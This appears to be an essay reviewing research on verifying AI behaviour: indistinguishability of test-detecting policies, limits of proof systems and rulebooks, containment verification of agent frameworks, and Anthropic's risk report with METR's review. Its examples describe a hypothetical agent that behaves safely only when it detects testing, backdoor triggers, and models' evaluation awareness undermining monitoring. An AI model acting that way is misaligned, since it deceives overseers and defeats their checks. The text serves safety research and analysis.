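*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) considers policies that can detect signs of being tested. In one example, an agent crosses a 10 × 10 grid that contains deadly lava. All 1,000 test layouts have guardrails beside the bridge, but only half of the layouts in real use do. One possible agent takes the safe path when it sees plenty of guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut past the lava. On the tests, it behaves exactly like an agent that always avoids the lava.

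The three-neuron bump is a simple instance of the theorem. If two policies agree on everything the tests cover but differ elsewhere, no test in the set can distinguish them. Santos-Grueiro calls this normative indistinguishability. The result follows almost directly from its assumptions.

A second result is more informative. Let I be the amount of information that the agent's observations carry about whether it is being tested, where tests and real use are equally likely. The probability of any action can then differ between tests and real use by at most

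√(2I).

If I is 0.005 nats, or about 0.007 bits, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. Making tests more realistic therefore limits how differently the agent can behave in them on average. A 10-point difference could still include a rare and very harmful betrayal.

The theorem applies to a single, finite network, but only when the evidence consists of test results. Two networks that behave differently on some input must have different weights, so reading the weights provides evidence that the theorem leaves out. Santos-Grueiro also says that getting past the limit requires information beyond inputs and outputs. The theorem doesn't establish whether anyone can extract that information from a large network.

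### Proofs about complexity

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims a limit that no amount of computing power could remove. The paper encodes one exchange as a string x that contains the input, the system's output and the rules. P(x) means that the output obeys the rules, and K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x. The theorem states that, for any sound proof system, there is a limit beyond which it can't prove any statement of the form

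P(x) and K(x) > n.

Suppose the system could prove, for arbitrarily large n, that some string x has no program shorter than n bits. We could then write a program that searches all possible proofs, stops at the first one that proves such a statement for a given n, and outputs its x. This program needs only a fixed amount of code plus the digits of n, so for large n it is much shorter than n bits. But it outputs x, which was proved to have no program that short. This is a contradiction, so the system can't prove such statements for arbitrarily large n.

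The argument is valid, and it essentially adds P(x) to a theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. But it doesn't support Hasan's conclusion that no verifier can certify all the compliant exchanges above a given complexity. The theorem prevents us from proving that an exchange is complex, not from proving that it obeys the rules.

For example, suppose the rules cap the price at 100 dollars. An exchange might contain a million random digits, which no short program can produce, followed by a price of 90 dollars. Anyone can prove that the exchange complies by reading the price. The same goes for any rule that a program can check, because running the check proves compliance.

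The theorem also concerns single exchanges, not networks, so for our purposes it does not limit what we can prove about a counterpart with fixed weights.

### Rulebooks for every program

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines a gatekeeper who reads programs and decides which ones may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones, and must back every verdict with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The table shows what such evidence can establish when programs have unlimited time and memory.

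| Requirement | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Never let the published output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

The first row matches what a search can establish about a closed loop. The paper builds on the same ideas as Rice's theorem and adds an explicit example of a safe program that a rulebook cannot certify. For any rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program, one can write a program that searches for the rulebook's certificate of that program's safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. If the rulebook certified this program, the program would perform the forbidden action, so the rulebook would have certified an unsafe program. The rulebook therefore never certifies the program, the search never ends,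 and the program is safe. The program is only slightly longer than the rulebook's checking code.

A time limit on a program makes every question about its behavior decidable, but the check can still be slow. A program can run the checker on itself and, if the checker finishes before the time limit, do the opposite of what it predicted. An always-correct checker therefore needs about as long on such a program as the program is allowed to run. For programs with m bits of memory, this takes on the order of 2^m steps in the worst case, or about 10^30 steps for 100 bits.

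These results do not rule out a proof about one fixed network. The theorem shows that no single rulebook covers every safe program, but the argument about the omitted program also proves that program safe to anyone who knows the rulebook is sound. The main theorem covers an unlimited class of programs, which excludes a network with fixed weights and limited memory in a finite environment. The 2^m bound applies only to checkers that must be right about every program.

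Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, which had 24 instructions, an 8-step run missed 30% of the unsafe ones and a 32-step run missed 0.2%. A 128-step run missed none at any program length. Short tests fail mainly on programs designed to defeat them. A counterpart could design such a program, but we can refuse any program that our checker doesn't certify, although we would lose some safe partners.

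The paper ends with advice on writing requirements. A finite record can confirm that something has happened, but not that something will never happen. "Has placed 1,000 dollars in escrow before delivery" is therefore easier to establish than "will never cheat us".

### Containment verification

We can sometimes avoid the question of the counterpart's motives by proving that it can't take certain actions. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) does this for an agentic framework, the software that turns a language model's output into actions such as reading a file or calling a tool. It proves properties of the framework and assumes nothing about the model. The formal proof represents the model as a procedure with no code that may return any action at any time, which programmers call "havoc".

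A rule in this approach is a statement

Π(s, a, e, s′)

about the state s before a step, the action a that the model requests, the event e that the framework actually carries out, and the state s′ afterward. The event can be "nothing happens", which is how the framework rejects a request. The proof has three parts:

1. Write a simple abstract version of the framework and prove that it obeys the rule for every possible sequence of requested actions.
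2. Prove that the detailed version starts in a state that matches the abstract one.
3. Prove that every step of the detailed version matches a step of the abstract one, with the same request and a corresponding event, and that the rule carries over.

By induction, the detailed version obeys the rule at every step, however long the agent runs. The reasoning is the same as for an invariant, but it doesn't require a bound on what the network does.

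Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a deliberately small framework whose interface has four kinds of action. They proved that it reads files only inside one chosen folder, calls only tools on an approved list, and never exceeds a set number of steps. They wrote the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, then used Dafny to translate the verified program into Python. Checking each path through the framework took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

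As with verified tools, the proof holds for any weights, so a backdoor doesn't invalidate it. A secret trigger might make the model request a forbidden file, but the framework will reject the request.

The method's main assumption is that every effect on the outside world passes through the verified interface. If the agent can also run arbitrary Python code, the proof doesn't cover what that code does. A very broad action causes the same problem inside the interface. For example, if an approved tool can run any command on the computer, the approved list restricts almost nothing. The proof also assumes that the operating system, the hardware, Dafny and the small piece of code that converts the model's text into actions all work correctly.

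The rule being proved can also be wrong. Moon and Varshney used language models to write specifications and proofs because Dalrymple and colleagues had identified this work as a bottleneck for guaranteed safe AI. In one test, the agent looked up documents, but the template for the safety rules had no field for this action. A language model that could see the framework's code left the closest field empty. The rule about that field was then trivially true, because the field contained nothing that could violate it. Three automated quality checks and the Dafny verifier all accepted the result. An agent that receives such a proof has to check that the rule covers the actions it cares about.

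### Which betrayals are actions

Containment verification covers only properties of actions, events and system state, because nothing else appears in Π. Sending an email is an action, so a rule can limit who receives it, how long it is and how many emails the counterpart sends per day. It can also ban particular words. But whether the email misleads us depends on what the words mean and what is true, so Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, non-deception and non-manipulation.

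Many betrayals consist of actions, though. A model acting as a buyer betrays the seller if it accepts the goods and then doesn't pay, whatever it wrote beforehand. A limit on payments can't prevent this, but the buyer could deposit the money at the start with software that releases it when the courier confirms delivery, without further input from the model. Payment on delivery is then a property of ordinary code, and we can prove it without knowing whether the buyer is honest.

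This moves some of the trust elsewhere, because the courier's confirmation may be false and we need evidence that the software holding the money is the program we checked. The buyer also has to give up some control over its money. The arrangement covers only what the two sides anticipated, but long relationships depend on how each side behaves when something unexpected happens.

People outside verification research are also interested in this kind of guarantee. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society ranked ways to improve AI security, and formal verification came ninth in importance. The entry describes provable mechanisms that prevent specific dangerous actions, such as an AI system copying data out without permission, rather than proofs that a model has good intentions. The paper discloses that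 one author could benefit from this recommendation, having co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing AI agents.

### What developers with full access can show

Besides their models' weights, AI developers have the training data, records of how training went, and logs of what the models do inside the company. If anyone could prove that a large language model won't turn against the people it works with, its developers could.

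Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) doesn't attempt such a proof. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argues in it that as of July 2026 the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Misalignment here means roughly that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. The argument consists of claims about likelihood. One of them is that severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown to the company is "very unlikely", and four kinds of evidence support it:

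| Evidence | How likely it makes such misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial | Somewhat unlikely |
| The specific training of these models | Somewhat unlikely |
| An assessment of the models' alignment | Unlikely |

Several moderately strong pieces of evidence can make a strong case if they don't all fail for the same reason. A model that recognizes when someone is testing it could undermine more than one of them. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations and says that models may be aware of evaluations more often than the company believes. It also says its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if the models did have this kind of misalignment.

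*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was produced by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review but made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions.

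METR's best guess is that Anthropic is right and the risk was low. But its main reason is that the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not that the safeguards or the alignment training worked. METR calls the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and isn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR also got the impression, from examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, that the company's monitoring is weaker than the public evidence suggests.

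Better access might produce a more confident judgment, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers haven't agreed on how to measure the risk that more capable AI systems will try to escape human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

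An agent that receives only a counterpart's weights is in a worse position than Anthropic, because it lacks the training history and the logs. It also can't rely on METR's main reason for reassurance, that the model can't cause a catastrophe, because a counterpart that can't do so could still break a promise about an invoice.
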